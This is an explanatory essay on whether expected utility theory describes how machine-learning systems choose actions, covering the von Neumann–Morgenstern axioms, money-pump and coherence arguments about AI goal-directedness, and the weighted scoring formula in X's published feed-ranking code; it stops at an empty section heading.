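# Does utility maximisation describe how deployed machine-learning systems choose actions?

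## Utility functions, decision trees and the maximising agent

Decision theory is the study of how choices depend on what an agent believes and values. It developed in economics, philosophy and statistics, and computer scientists later adopted it as a design for artificial agents. The orthodox version, expected utility theory, has one basic rule, which is roughly that an agent facing uncertainty should prefer the option with the greatest expected value, by the agent's own measure of value (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Decision Theory*, 2015). In the encyclopedia, "agent" means something that can deliberate, usually a person. AI courses use the word more loosely. Lecture slides from UT Austin define an agent as anything that perceives and acts, and this is the sense that covers machines.

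Machine-learning systems are programs that get their behaviour from training on data rather than from rules written by hand. A deployed system is one that people use for real tasks, such as a recommender that orders videos or a language model that repairs software. All such systems select actions in some sense. Asking whether utility maximisation describes how they do so raises two questions. The first is whether the system computes expected utilities and takes the action with the largest. The second is whether its choices fit some utility function, however it produces them. The answers can differ, because a system might compute values too erratically for its choices to fit any utility function, and a system that computes no values might still choose consistently enough to fit one.

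### Outcomes, preferences and utility

An outcome is a way things could turn out. Philosophers often use a stricter notion. For example, Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* defines a final outcome as a description of the world that captures everything the agent cares about. A preference is a ranking of two options. An agent strictly prefers A to B if it ranks A higher, and is indifferent between them if it ranks them equally.

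A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes, with higher numbers for preferred ones. If only the order of the numbers matters, the utility is ordinal. For an agent that prefers cocoa to coffee and coffee to tea, the utilities of tea, coffee and cocoa could be 1, 2 and 3, or 1, 2 and 1,000. Ordinal utility is enough for an agent that knows exactly which outcome each action leads to, or one that judges each action only by its worst possible outcome.

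When an agent maximises average utility over uncertain outcomes, its choice can depend on the size of the utilities as well as their order. *Rational Decisions*, Russell and Song's lecture slides for Berkeley's introductory AI course, shows this with two gambles. The first leads to outcomes worth 0 or 40 with equal chances, and the second to outcomes worth 20 or 30. The averages are 20 and 25, so the agent prefers the second gamble. Squaring all four values keeps their order but changes the averages to 800 and 650, so the agent prefers the first.

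Averaging therefore requires cardinal utility, in which the sizes of the gaps between utilities are meaningful. The standard way to measure these gaps uses lotteries, which are sets of outcomes with a probability attached to each. In the encyclopedia's example, someone prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam as a holiday destination. This person compares Bangkok for certain with a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and the odds are adjusted until the two options seem equally good. If that happens at a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, Bangkok is three quarters of the way up the scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. Its utility is 0.75 if Amsterdam is set at 0 and Cardiff at 1, or 4 if they are set at 1 and 5. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature, so the numbers do not measure absolute desirability and cannot be used to compare one person's utility with another's.

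Utility in this sense differs from money. Poole and Mackworth (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence 3e, Lecture 12.1*, ask whether the reader would prefer $1,000,000 for certain or an even chance of $2,000,000 or nothing. Both options pay $1,000,000 on average, so anyone who takes the sure million assigns less utility to the second million than to the first.

The expected utility of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

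EU(action) = Σ P(outcome | action) × u(outcome)

The probabilities in a lottery are given, but in most decisions outside gambling the agent has to supply its own. The statistician Leonard Savage extended the theory to these decisions in 1954, using the agent's degrees of belief in place of stated odds.

### The four axioms

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that if an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy four axioms, there is a utility function whose expected value ranks the lotteries as the agent does. Preferences that satisfy the axioms are called coherent. The axioms are easiest to understand through cases that test them.

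Completeness means that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Suppose one option is that two more people learn to read, and the other is that two more people reach the age of sixty. Someone who has no view on which is better violates completeness, because having no view is different from judging them equally good. Poole and Mackworth defend the axiom by arguing that agents have to act. This defence treats preference as much the same thing as choice, which many philosophers do not accept.

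Transitivity means that an agent which ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, also ranks A at least as high as C. In Gustafsson's example, a coffee drinker violates transitivity. The drinker cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, and prefers less sugar in each of those pairs. But the drinker can taste the difference between one lump and three, and prefers three because they like sweet coffee. The drinker therefore prefers one lump to two, two to three, and three to one, and a trader could exploit this cycle for money.

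Continuity requires that, for any three options ranked from worst to best, some gamble between the worst and the best is exactly as good as the middle one. Suppose the worst is death, the middle is the status quo and the best is a gain of $10. Many people say they would not accept any risk of death for $10, but according to the encyclopedia entry, the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, which carries a small risk of death.

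Independence means that if B is at least as good as A, it is still at least as good after the agent mixes each of them with the same third option in the same proportion. The economist Maurice Allais devised the best-known counterexample in the 1950s. One version uses a hundred numbered tickets. In the first choice, one option pays $2,400 whatever the ticket. The other pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34, and $2,400 on the rest. Many people take the sure $2,400. The second choice is the same except that tickets 35 to 100 pay nothing under either option, and many of the same people switch to the gamble on $2,500. No utility function fits both answers, because the first implies that 0.34 u($2,400) exceeds 0.33 u($2,500) + 0.01 u($0), and the second implies the reverse.

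AI textbooks divide the axioms a little differently. Poole and Mackworth, for instance, list as a separate axiom the condition that an agent prefers a larger chance of the better prize.

### Working a decision tree backwards

A decision tree is a diagram of an agent's choices, conventionally drawn as squares, and chance events, drawn as circles. Poole and Mackworth draw one for a delivery robot that can wear protective pads or not, and can take a short route past some stairs or a longer, safer one. Each of the four combinations can end with or without an accident, so the tree has eight outcomes. A simpler example, with a courier robot, is enough to show the arithmetic.

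The courier has a parcel to deliver. The highway gives a utility of 100 when it is clear (80% of the time) and 20 when it is jammed (20% of the time). A side road always gives 75. The courier can also check the traffic first, which lowers the final utility by 5.

Backward induction solves the tree from its far end. It starts with the last choices, works out which option the agent would take there, and carries the resulting values back to the earlier choices. The branches without a traffic check need only one step:

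- Highway: 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 20 = 84
- Side road: 75

The third branch contains another choice. If the report shows a clear highway, the courier compares 100 with 75 and takes the highway. If it shows a jam, the courier compares 20 with 75 and takes the side road. Checking is therefore worth 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 75 − 5 = 90, and the courier should check first.

The 75 in that last sum depends on a prediction of what the courier itself will do later. A courier that paid for the report and then took the highway regardless would get 84 − 5 = 79, less than the 84 it would have got without the report. Poole and Mackworth's chapter *Planning with Uncertainty* makes the same point about medical tests, which may hurt the patient and still be worth doing because of the treatment decisions they make possible.

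The tree also shows how much the report is worth. NTNU's lecture slides *Rational decisions* define the value of a piece of information as the expected value of the best action with it, minus the expected value of the best action without it. For the courier that is 95 − 84 = 11, so an accurate report is worth getting if doing so reduces utility by less than 11. The sizes of the utilities matter as well as their order. If the utility of a jam is lowered from 20 to −50, the ranking of the outcomes is unchanged, but the highway now averages 70, which is worse than the side road. Checking is still worth 90, because a courier that checks always avoids the jam.

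A decision-tree classifier in machine learning shares its name and branching shape with the decision trees of decision theory, but its branches test features of an input (is the applicant's income above $40,000?) and its leaves hold predicted labels. An algorithm builds the tree from examples instead of solving it from the end backwards, and the tree contains no utilities or choices by an agent.

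### Choosing with some randomness

A strict maximiser takes the best option every time, even if it leads by a hair. Real choosers, human and artificial, often spread their choices. The softmax rule is a common way to write this down. It picks each option with probability proportional to the exponential of its score, after dividing the score by a number T, the temperature:

P(option i) = exp(u(i)/T) / Σ exp(u(j)/T)

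If three options have utilities 2, 1 and 0, their exponentials at temperature 1 are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 doubles the differences between the scaled utilities, and the probabilities become 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. As the temperature falls towards zero, the rule approaches strict maximising, and as it rises, the probabilities approach equality. Language models use the same formula to draw their next piece of text, though their scores need not measure how good any outcome is.

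With two options, the rule makes the probability of choosing one an S-shaped logistic function of the difference between their utilities. If the courier could not check the traffic and applied softmax at temperature 10 to the highway, at 84, and the other road, at 75, it would take the highway about 71% of the time. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) fits a curve of this kind to language models' choices between a sure sum and a gamble. The steepness of the fitted curve corresponds to 1/T, and a separate constant represents any general tendency to gamble.

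Unlike strict maximising, softmax depends on the scale of the utilities, which is arbitrary in expected utility theory. Multiplying every utility by ten leaves a maximiser's choices unchanged, but it makes softmax favour the highest-utility options much more strongly unless the temperature is also raised tenfold.

The random utility model produces similar behaviour with a chooser that does maximise. The chooser picks the option with the highest sum of utility and noise, and the noise is drawn afresh on each occasion. Suppose the utilities are again 2, 1 and 0, and the noise on one occasion is −0.4, 0.9 and 0.3. The totals are 1.6, 1.9 and 0.3, so the chooser picks the second option although the first has higher utility. The noise may represent real fluctuation in the chooser, or influences that the observer cannot see.

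If the noise terms are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution with scale T (a bell-like curve with a long right tail), the choice frequencies match the softmax rule exactly. An observer who sees only the frequencies cannot tell whether the system adds noise to its scores and picks the highest or calculates probabilities and samples from them. A good softmax fit is therefore weak evidence about how the system chooses.

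### The rational agent in AI textbooks

Early AI researchers mostly built agents on logic. These agents searched for a sequence of steps that would provably reach a goal. According to *What is AI?* (2024), a reader's notes on the standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, methods from probability theory and machine learning later produced agents that could decide under uncertainty and aim for the best expected outcome. *What is AI?* calls the general approach, in which people supply an objective and the machine pursues it, the "standard model" of the field.

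Uncertainty forced the change from goals to utilities. An agent that cannot guarantee its goal might try to maximise the probability of reaching it, but this can make it far too cautious. *Planning with Uncertainty* gives the example of an agent whose only goal is to minimise its chance of injury in a car accident. It would never get into a car, walk down a sidewalk or visit the ground floor of a building. A goal alone also treats all failures alike, when some are much worse than others. Utilities let the designer weigh a likely small loss against an unlikely disaster. A theory of how to do that already existed, and the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* credits its account of utility to von Neumann and Morgenstern, and to Savage.

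The definition of rationality changed as the methods did. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Russell and Norvig (1995) began with an agent that "does the right thing" and, as a first approximation, defined the right action as the one that makes the agent most successful. In their later course, Russell and Song state explicitly that a rational agent should choose the action that maximises its expected utility, given its knowledge.

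This defines good behaviour but leaves the mechanism open. Russell and Song say that a rational agent does not have to represent utilities or probabilities at all, and give the example of a lookup table for perfect tic-tac-toe. The table lists a move for every position, and it plays as well as any program that searches ahead and scores positions, without doing either.

The lookup table is a simple example of a policy, a rule that turns a situation into an action, or into probabilities over actions. In current systems the policy is often a trained neural network. Reward is the number that scores behaviour during training, and the training procedure uses it to adjust the policy. Reward in this sense differs from a utility function, which ranks outcomes for an agent that is choosing, though people often speak of reward as the trained system's utility function. The trained policy may or may not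 contain anything that resembles the reward.

### Literal and as-if maximisers

A literal maximiser computes a value for each of its options and takes the option with the highest value. An as-if maximiser is a system whose choices fit some utility function, regardless of what it computes internally. A courier that calculates values of 84, 75 and 90 for three branches and then takes the third is a literal maximiser. A courier that only follows a stored instruction to check the traffic and avoid jams behaves the same way on this problem, but is at most an as-if maximiser.

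A system can literally maximise a number without following expected utility theory. A recommender might compute the predicted watch time of each video and show the one with the highest, but that number need not measure how good the outcome is for anyone. The as-if claim, that a system's choices fit a utility function, is informative only after someone has settled which outcomes count as the same. Gustafsson notes that if an observer may divide outcomes as finely as they like, any apparent inconsistency disappears, because the agent can always be described as choosing between slightly different things.

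Economists and philosophers have argued for decades over a similar distinction as it applies to people. Dietrich and List's *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (2016) sets out the two sides. Behaviourists hold that preferences and utilities only redescribe patterns of behaviour, while mentalists hold that they are real states, as real as electrons, that explain the behaviour. Dietrich and List's main opponents are the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, who argued in 2008 that the content of an economic theory consists entirely of what it implies about choices. On that view, two theories that imply the same choices are the same theory.

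Dietrich and List reply that this confuses the evidence for a theory with its content. Archaeologists, for example, use pots and pans as evidence for theories about how people lived. The available evidence also grows as new instruments make more of the world observable. Dietrich and List also reject the assumption that explanations of behaviour must take the form of maximising something, and regard the form of those explanations as an empirical matter.

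The point about evidence is stronger for machines than for people, because engineers can read a program's code and record what happens inside a neural network. They may therefore be able to tell apart two couriers that drive identically. The literal reading is narrower than mentalism because it is a claim about computation. Dietrich and List deny that psychology reduces to brain processes, and a mentalist of their kind could credit a system with real preferences even if no component stored a utility or multiplied it by a probability.

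Thoma (2021), in *Folk psychology and the interpretation of decision theory*, argues that even those who want explanations in terms of beliefs and desires should treat the preferences in decision-theoretic models as facts about choice. Guala, in *Preferences*, takes preferences to be dispositions that depend on beliefs and can have many different causal bases, rather than mental states or facts about choice. Guala's view suits machines rather well, because a stored table and a search program might share a disposition to avoid jams and have almost nothing else in common.

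In *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, Okasha (2015) favours the mentalistic reading of decision theory for describing how agents choose, but considers the behaviouristic reading indispensable for saying how they ought to choose. Richard Bradley's introductory chapter *Decision Theory* likewise distinguishes descriptive decision theory, which explains and predicts the choices that individuals and groups make, from normative decision theory, which concerns the choices they should make.

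Used normatively, utility theory can provide a standard for judging choices without describing how anyone made them. A dispatcher who accepts the courier's numbers can say that taking the highway unchecked has an expected utility 6 points lower than the best plan. This judgement uses the dispatcher's utilities, so it is the same whether a planning program, a trained network, a person or a coin toss chose the route, even if the chooser has no utilities.

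## What the theorems about rational choice do and do not show

The case for treating capable machines as utility maximisers usually starts from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. It concerns lotteries with finitely many possible outcomes, and it runs in both directions. An agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that, for any two lotteries X and Y:

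the agent ranks X at least as high as Y exactly when Σ P(o | X) u(o) ≥ Σ P(o | Y) u(o)

The sums run over the possible outcomes o. An agent that breaks even one axiom has no such function.

These results are called representation theorems because they show that preferences with a certain structure can be described compactly with numbers. Suppose a courier's parcel can arrive on time, arrive late or get lost. There are infinitely many lotteries over these three outcomes, but if the courier satisfies the axioms, three numbers determine its choices among all of them. With utilities of 1, 0.6 and 0, the courier prefers a guaranteed late delivery to a gamble between on-time delivery and loss only if the chance of on-time delivery is below 60%. Mathematicians construct the utility function from the preferences. The theorem does not imply that the agent consults the function, or that agents that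 break the axioms come to harm.

Savage's theorem derives the probabilities instead of taking them as given. It uses states of the world (such as a clear or a jammed highway), consequences, and acts, which assign a consequence to each state. The only information about the agent is its ranking of the acts. If that ranking satisfies Savage's axioms, it determines a probability for each event and a utility for each consequence, and the agent ranks acts by expected utility.

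The probabilities come from the agent's attitudes to bets. If the courier would rather win a prize when the highway is clear than win it when the highway is jammed, it treats a clear highway as more likely. If it is indifferent between winning the prize when the highway is clear and winning it in a lottery where it holds 80 of the 100 tickets, its probability for a clear highway is 0.8.

People often defend expected utility theory by arguing that it protects agents from exploitation. *Savage's Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima* (2026) describes a gap in that protection, and *Savage Without Monotonicity* (2026) presents the same result for a machine-learning conference. In Savage's version of the theory, probabilities only have to add up over finitely many events, so an event with positive probability can consist of infinitely many pieces that each have probability zero. Suppose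 one act improves on another by 1 unit of utility on the first piece, 1/2 on the second, 1/3 on the third, and so on. The first thousand pieces together have probability zero, and the improvement on the rest is below 1/1,000, so the expected improvement is also below 1/1,000. The same argument works for any number of pieces, so the expected improvement must be zero. The theory therefore ranks the two acts equally, although one is better throughout an event with positive probability.

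The tie requires infinitely many different outcomes, so it doesn't matter in practice for a courier. But it shows that maximising expected utility and avoiding inferior options are separate properties, even for an agent that satisfies every axiom.

### How a money pump works

A money pump is a series of trades in which an agent pays for something it could have kept for free. *Money-Pump Arguments* opens with an example from the 1950s. An academic has an offer of a full professorship at $5,000, and the dean has two other contracts available. The academic prefers an assistant professorship at $6,000 to the full professorship because it pays much more. They prefer an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant one, and the full professorship to the associate one, because in each case the higher post carries more prestige for slightly less money. The dean charges $20 for each exchange.

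| Trade | Gives up | Receives | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Full professor, $5,000 | Assistant professor, $6,000 | $20 |
| 2 | Assistant professor, $6,000 | Associate professor, $5,500 | $40 |
| 3 | Associate professor, $5,500 | Full professor, $5,000 | $60 |

The academic now has the original contract and $60 less, and the dean can start again.

An academic who knew about all three offers in advance could avoid losing $60 by reasoning backwards from the last one. They would accept the third trade if they reached it, so accepting the second would leave them with their original contract and that loss. They would rather keep the assistant post, so they stop after the first trade, having paid $20 for a contract they prefer to their original one.

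Gustafsson therefore rearranges the offers so that foresight does not help. The dean first asks for $20 to let the academic keep the full professorship and to make no further offers. If the academic refuses, the dean offers to swap it for the associate post for free, and if they refuse that too, for the assistant post, also for free. Refusing all three offers would leave the academic with the full professorship at no charge. But they would accept the assistant post if they reached that offer, so when the dean offers the associate post, they are choosing between associate and assistant, and they take associate. The first offer is then a choice between a full professorship for $20 and a free associate professorship. The academic pays if they prefer the full professorship to the associate one by more than $20.

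The money-pump argument works against cyclic preferences. The other axioms need their own arguments, several of which depend on completeness. Gustafsson's argument for transitivity assumes completeness, and the argument for independence assumes both completeness and transitivity. For continuity, Gustafsson finds only something close to a money pump. An agent that violates continuity might pay a penny to avoid a risk of death, whether the risk is one in a million or one in a billion, but it never suffers a sure loss.

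### From money pumps to predictions about AI

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in the 2000s that AI systems with goals would come to express those goals as utility functions and maximise them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the risks of AI, later gave a more careful version, which Richard Ngo's *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) quotes. In outline:

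1. An agent that violates the axioms will sometimes follow a dominated strategy, meaning that another available strategy would have served its own preferences better.
2. Strong enough optimisation removes failures of this kind when they are easy to compute.
3. People should therefore not expect to be able to predict, in advance, any violation by a highly optimised agent.

This is a claim about as-if maximisers, and it allows for violations too subtle for people to foresee.

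The philosopher Elliott Thornley objected in 2023 that no theorem supports the first step. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage connect axioms to expected utility but are not about losses. Dutch book arguments concern guaranteed losses, but they constrain an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. The complete class theorem concerns domination, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. Money-pump arguments come closer to supporting the first step, but they rely on assumptions about how agents choose, and Thornley doubts one of these.

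The doubtful assumption is completeness. A donor might have a voucher that funds a reading programme, be able to swap it for one that funds a clinic, and rank neither above the other. If the donor were indifferent, adding a dollar to either voucher would make them prefer that one, but if they cannot compare reading with health, they would still have no preference. Philosophers call this inability to compare a preferential gap, and completeness rules it out.

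A trader might try to exploit the gap by swapping the donor's reading voucher for the clinic voucher, then offering to swap back for a dollar. Neither trade goes against the donor's preferences, but a donor who accepts both has paid a dollar for the voucher they started with. They can avoid this by never taking an option that is worse than one they have already turned down. The donor has already given up the reading voucher for free, so they refuse to buy it back and keep the clinic voucher. They lose nothing by their own standards, because they did not prefer the reading voucher minus a dollar to the clinic voucher.

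Thornley argues that the rule protects an agent from every money pump for completeness and never makes it act against a preference. The argument assumes that the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows the offers in advance and can work backwards. Suppose the rule excluded B because B was worse than an earlier option A, and so forced the agent to take C even though it preferred B. Then C would also be worse than A. Moving on from A could only have led to something worse, so an agent that worked backwards would have taken A. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) cites work by Petersen that develops a formal choice rule with the same protective effect.

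### The replies to Thornley

Gustafsson's book contains a more elaborate pump for agents with gaps. The donor again starts with the reading voucher and receives up to four offers, any of which ends the trading if they accept:

1. Pay $1 and keep the reading voucher.
2. Pay $2 and keep the reading voucher.
3. Take the clinic voucher for nothing.
4. Take the clinic voucher and pay $1.

Refusing all four offers would leave the donor with the reading voucher at no cost. Gustafsson assumes that the donor is cautious and accepts an offer if refusing it could lead to something worse but not to anything better. At the fourth offer, the donor might accept or refuse. At the third, they accept, because refusing might mean paying $1 for the clinic voucher and could bring nothing they prefer to getting it free. The second offer is therefore a choice between paying $2 for the reading voucher and getting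 the clinic voucher free, and they might choose either. So the donor pays $1 at the first offer, because refusing might lead to a $2 payment and could not lead to anything better than paying $1.

Thornley's rule blocks this pump too. A donor who has refused to pay $1 for the reading voucher will not later pay $2 for it, so refusing the first offer is safe. Gustafsson answers that the rational choice at any point depends only on the options still reachable, so an option the donor gave up earlier should not affect what they do now. *Money-Pump Arguments* lists this principle among ten assumptions behind the case for completeness.

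The principle is plausible as a requirement of rationality, which is how Gustafsson defends it, but much less convincing as a prediction about machines. An engineer can give a program a list of the options it has refused and a rule for consulting the list, and the program will follow the rule whether or not doing so is rational. A system without such memory could not do this, so whether the principle describes a system's choices may depend on its design.

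In the online discussion of Thornley's objection, one critic argued that money pumps and the complete class theorem together supply the missing theorem. Roughly, the complete class theorem shows that a policy for choosing actions based on observations avoids domination if and only if it maximises expected utility for some set of probabilities that gives every possible circumstance a positive chance. The critic proposed deriving the theorem's assumptions from money pumps. An agent with circular preferences loses pennies as it trades round the circle, and an agent with a gap in its preferences will accept a swap in whichever direction the exploiter needs.

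Thornley replied that the penny trades rule out only circular preferences, which is not enough for transitivity. An agent with a gap also need not accept every swap, since it can follow the rule about refused options. Another participant suggested that an agent with a single gap would still behave almost exactly like a maximiser. Thornley agreed, but pointed out that an agent can have any number of gaps. For example, an agent might prefer one basket of apples and bananas to another only if it has more of one fruit and at least as many of the other. It would then not rank any two baskets where one has more apples and the other more bananas.

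Thornley seems right about the logic. How many gaps real systems have is an empirical question, and common methods of collecting data make it hard to answer. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) notes that the human preference data used to align AI systems generally come from people who had to pick one of two options and could not call them incomparable. Forcing a choice in this way can make a perfectly rational person look error-prone. Forced-choice tests of language models have the same limitation. To find a gap, the tester has to add a small bonus to one option and see whether the choices shift.

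### A utility function for any behaviour

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah attacked the argument from a different direction in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018). Suppose that capable systems do come to look like expected-utility maximisers. Shah argues that this would reveal nothing about their behaviour, because every system already looks like one. Take any policy, let h be everything that has happened so far and a be an action, and define:

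U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

The system earns 1 at every step, and no other behaviour could earn more. If a courier turns left, right and left at three junctions for no reason at all, its route scores 3 and every other route scores at most 2. (If a different action could make the run last longer, the definition needs an extra clause that sets all later utility to zero after the first departure from the policy.)

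Shah's examples include a robot that only twitches and an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with "A". Both maximise a utility function over whole histories, but neither is goal-directed in the ordinary sense of seeming to aim at something. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) also describes expected utility as trivial when it applies to whole histories.

This is compatible with Thornley's claim that an agent with preferential gaps has no utility function, because Shah and Thornley count different things as outcomes. The donor's outcomes are vouchers and dollars, and no utility function over those captures the donor's preferences. Shah's function is defined over entire histories, including which offers the donor refused, and some function over histories will fit whatever the donor does.

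Shah makes an exception for systems that explicitly represent a utility function and maximise it. Such a function has to be fairly simple, and Shah expects that maximising a simple function would usually produce goal-directed behaviour.

Ronny Fernandez's *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019) accepts Shah's construction but argues that it misses an important connection. For Fernandez, a system is goal-directed if treating it as a maximiser is the most efficient way to predict it. A short program that prints "twitch" repeatedly predicts the twitching robot perfectly. A program that models the world and searches for the action with the highest utility would be longer and no more accurate. A chess program is goal-directed in this sense, because asking which move would help it win is a far quicker way to predict its play than working through its code by hand.

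Shah objected in the comments that many people without technical knowledge can best model a laptop as pursuing some goal. Fernandez's test does depend on the observer when it measures the effort of prediction. It depends less on the observer when it measures the length of the predicting program, because changing the programming language alters that length by at most a fixed amount. But if the record of behaviour is short, that amount could decide the result.

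Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, also objects that Shah's argument concerns what is logically possible, whereas predictions about AI concern what is likely. Grace adds that behaviour an observer can explain as coherent may still conflict with what is going on inside the system. In Grace's example, an assistant program agrees to a gym membership at $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes at $7, and then accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. It now pays $6 for evening visits, a dollar more than the basic membership cost. Some utility function fits this sequence. But if the program contains something like a preference for better memberships and a preference for money, and weighs them differently in each comparison, it is wasting money by its own standards, so the program or its developers have a reason to change it. Grace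 expects such changes to leave a system pursuing much the same things with less waste, and rarely to produce anything like the twitching robot.

The strength of this pressure is unknown. Grace notes that people still give inconsistent answers to Allais's ticket problem, despite hundreds of thousands of years of biological and cultural evolution. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) lists conditions for a system to correct itself: it must detect the inconsistency, face losses large enough to matter, treat those losses as a reason to change, and be able to alter its own preferences. The parameters of many deployed models no longer change, so developers would have to retrain those models to correct any inconsistency. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* cites an argument by the philosopher Adam Bales that behaving like an expected-utility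 maximiser can have substantial drawbacks and brings only limited benefits.

### Restricting utility to states of the world

Shah's construction also fails if utilities can depend only on the state of the world at a given moment. Ngo considers an agent that pays $50 to travel from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco. If utilities can attach to whole histories, the agent may like round trips. If they attach only to being in each city, and the agent could have stayed put, the trip shows that its preferences are circular.

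Ngo objects that no theorem requires the restriction and that it excludes some ordinary goals. One example is writing a book that at least one person reads every year for a thousand years, because the state of the world at a single moment might not show whether anyone read the book in an earlier year. Ngo also points out that the traveller never returns to exactly the same state, since they are older and perhaps sunburnt, so an observer who calls the trip circular has to decide that these changes do not count. Ngo concludes that it would be better to stop using formal coherence to predict real behaviour and talk about goal-directedness instead, while admitting that this notion is subjective. Ngo later lost confidence in the post's two definitions of coherence but stood by its general argument.

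Gustafsson proposes treating two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between them. This suits a theory of rational choice, but it helps little in studying a machine, which may respond to differences that no rational agent would care about.

### What makes a utility description informative

An observer can still make the as-if claim testable by fixing the list of outcomes before looking at the choices. Suppose a tester offers a system every pair of outcomes on the list, and the system chooses by tossing a coin. With three outcomes, six of the eight possible sets of choices fit a ranking, so the system will look consistent 75% of the time. With ten outcomes there are 45 pairs, and random choices will fit a ranking only about once in ten million attempts, so passing the larger test is real evidence of consistency.

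A good utility description also needs few parameters compared with the number of choices it explains. Ten outcomes need ten utilities, but the zero point and the unit are arbitrary, so only eight are free parameters. If those eight reproduce a system's choices among several hundred lotteries, the description has captured a pattern. Shah's function needs an entry for every history, so it is no shorter than a list of what the system does.

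The description should also predict choices that were not used to fit it. A tester can estimate the utilities from half of the choices, use them to predict the other half, and compare the results with those of simpler rules, such as always picking the first option. A version of Shah's function built from observed behaviour fails this test because it contains no information about unobserved histories.

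The hardest test of a utility description is to change the situation. Someone who watched the agent that picks actions starting with "A" might conclude that it valued whatever those actions led to. Renaming the actions would expose the mistake, because the agent would still choose by letter, even when that led to a different outcome. A similar test works for the courier, whose best plan was to check the traffic when checking reduced utility by 5 units. If checking reduces utility by 20 instead, that plan yields only 75, less than the 84 from taking the highway without checking. A utility description predicts that the courier will then stop checking, whereas a courier following a stored instruction to check will continue. If the courier does stop, the description has passed a demanding test, although a trained network could have learned when to switch plans without calculating either figure.

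## Systems that score options and take the highest

Engineers have written something very like a utility function into the code of some deployed systems, such as the feed rankers that order posts on a social network, so nobody has to infer one from behaviour. X, formerly Twitter, released the code of its "For You" feed on 20 January 2026 (PPC Land, *X's algorithm source code drops*, 2026) and has added to it since. The May version of its public repository, xai-org/x-algorithm (X, 2026), describes the whole route from a request for the feed to a finished list of posts.

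### How X ranks a feed

1. The program collects the viewer's recent activity and the list of accounts they follow.
2. It retrieves candidate posts. Some are recent posts from followed accounts. To find others, a neural network turns the viewer and each post into lists of numbers, and the program takes the posts whose numbers best match the viewer's.
3. Filters remove duplicates, old posts, posts the viewer has already seen, and posts from accounts they have blocked or muted.
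4. A transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, predicts how likely this viewer is to like each remaining post, reply to it, share it, report it and so on.
5. The program multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results.
6. It adjusts the sums, for example by lowering the scores of repeated posts from one author, then sorts the posts and keeps the top ones.
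7. A last filter removes deleted posts, spam and violent material.

The fifth step is the one that resembles utility maximisation:

score(post) = Σ weight(reaction) × P(reaction | viewer, post)

Suppose the weights are 1 for a like, 10 for a reply and −100 for a report, and the network makes these predictions about two posts:

| | P(like) | P(reply) | P(report) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.0005 | 0.10 + 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.15 |
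| Post B | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.002 | 0.04 + 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.14 |

Post A ranks first. If an engineer halves the report weight to −50, A's score rises to 0.175 and B's to 0.24, so B ranks first, although the network's predictions have not changed.

The score is an expected utility if each reaction is worth a fixed number of points and the points add up. This holds even when reactions overlap (people who reply often like the post too), because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. But adding fixed points is a strong assumption, since a reply earns 10 points whether it is friendly or furious, unless the engineers define the two as separate reactions. If the probabilities are inaccurate, the score is only the network's estimate of an expected utility.

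### The published weights

X's May documentation gives the formula but not the values of its weights, which the company added on 13 August 2026. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian trade-press article, lists weights of 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply and 20 for copying the post's link. It also lists negative weights of −43.2 for "not interested", −58.8 for muting the author and −234 for reporting the post.

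The weights multiply one viewer's predicted probabilities, not the number of likes or reports a post has received. X's developers added a note saying so the next day, after some readers divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels out 468 likes. The ratio applies to changes in the predicted probabilities. Raising the predicted chance of a report by 0.001 lowers a post's score by 0.234 points, as much as lowering the predicted chance of a like by 0.468.

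The developers also explained that the number is so large because reports are on average more than a thousand times rarer than likes, and a small weight would leave them with almost no influence on the score. The weights are slightly odd as utilities, because the probabilities already account for rarity, and an engineer who raises a weight because a reaction is rare partly undoes that adjustment. The formula works the same way whatever the engineer's reason, so readers cannot infer from the weights how bad anyone at X thinks a report is.

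The current weights are also public, though they change often. Mick's thread *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, written after 24 November 2026, gives 0.708 for a like, −55.72 for "not interested" and still −234 for a report. Only the ratios between the weights affect the order of the weighted sums. The penalty for "not interested" has grown since August, but the weight of a like has grown faster, so the penalty has fallen from about 86 likes to about 79. The penalty for a report has fallen from 468 likes to about 330.

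The published code does not fully show how X's live feed works. Mick found labels for posts that fish for replies and X's description of the penalty (predicted replies stop counting), but the final switch that applies the penalty is not in the public code.

### Choosing the weights for each request

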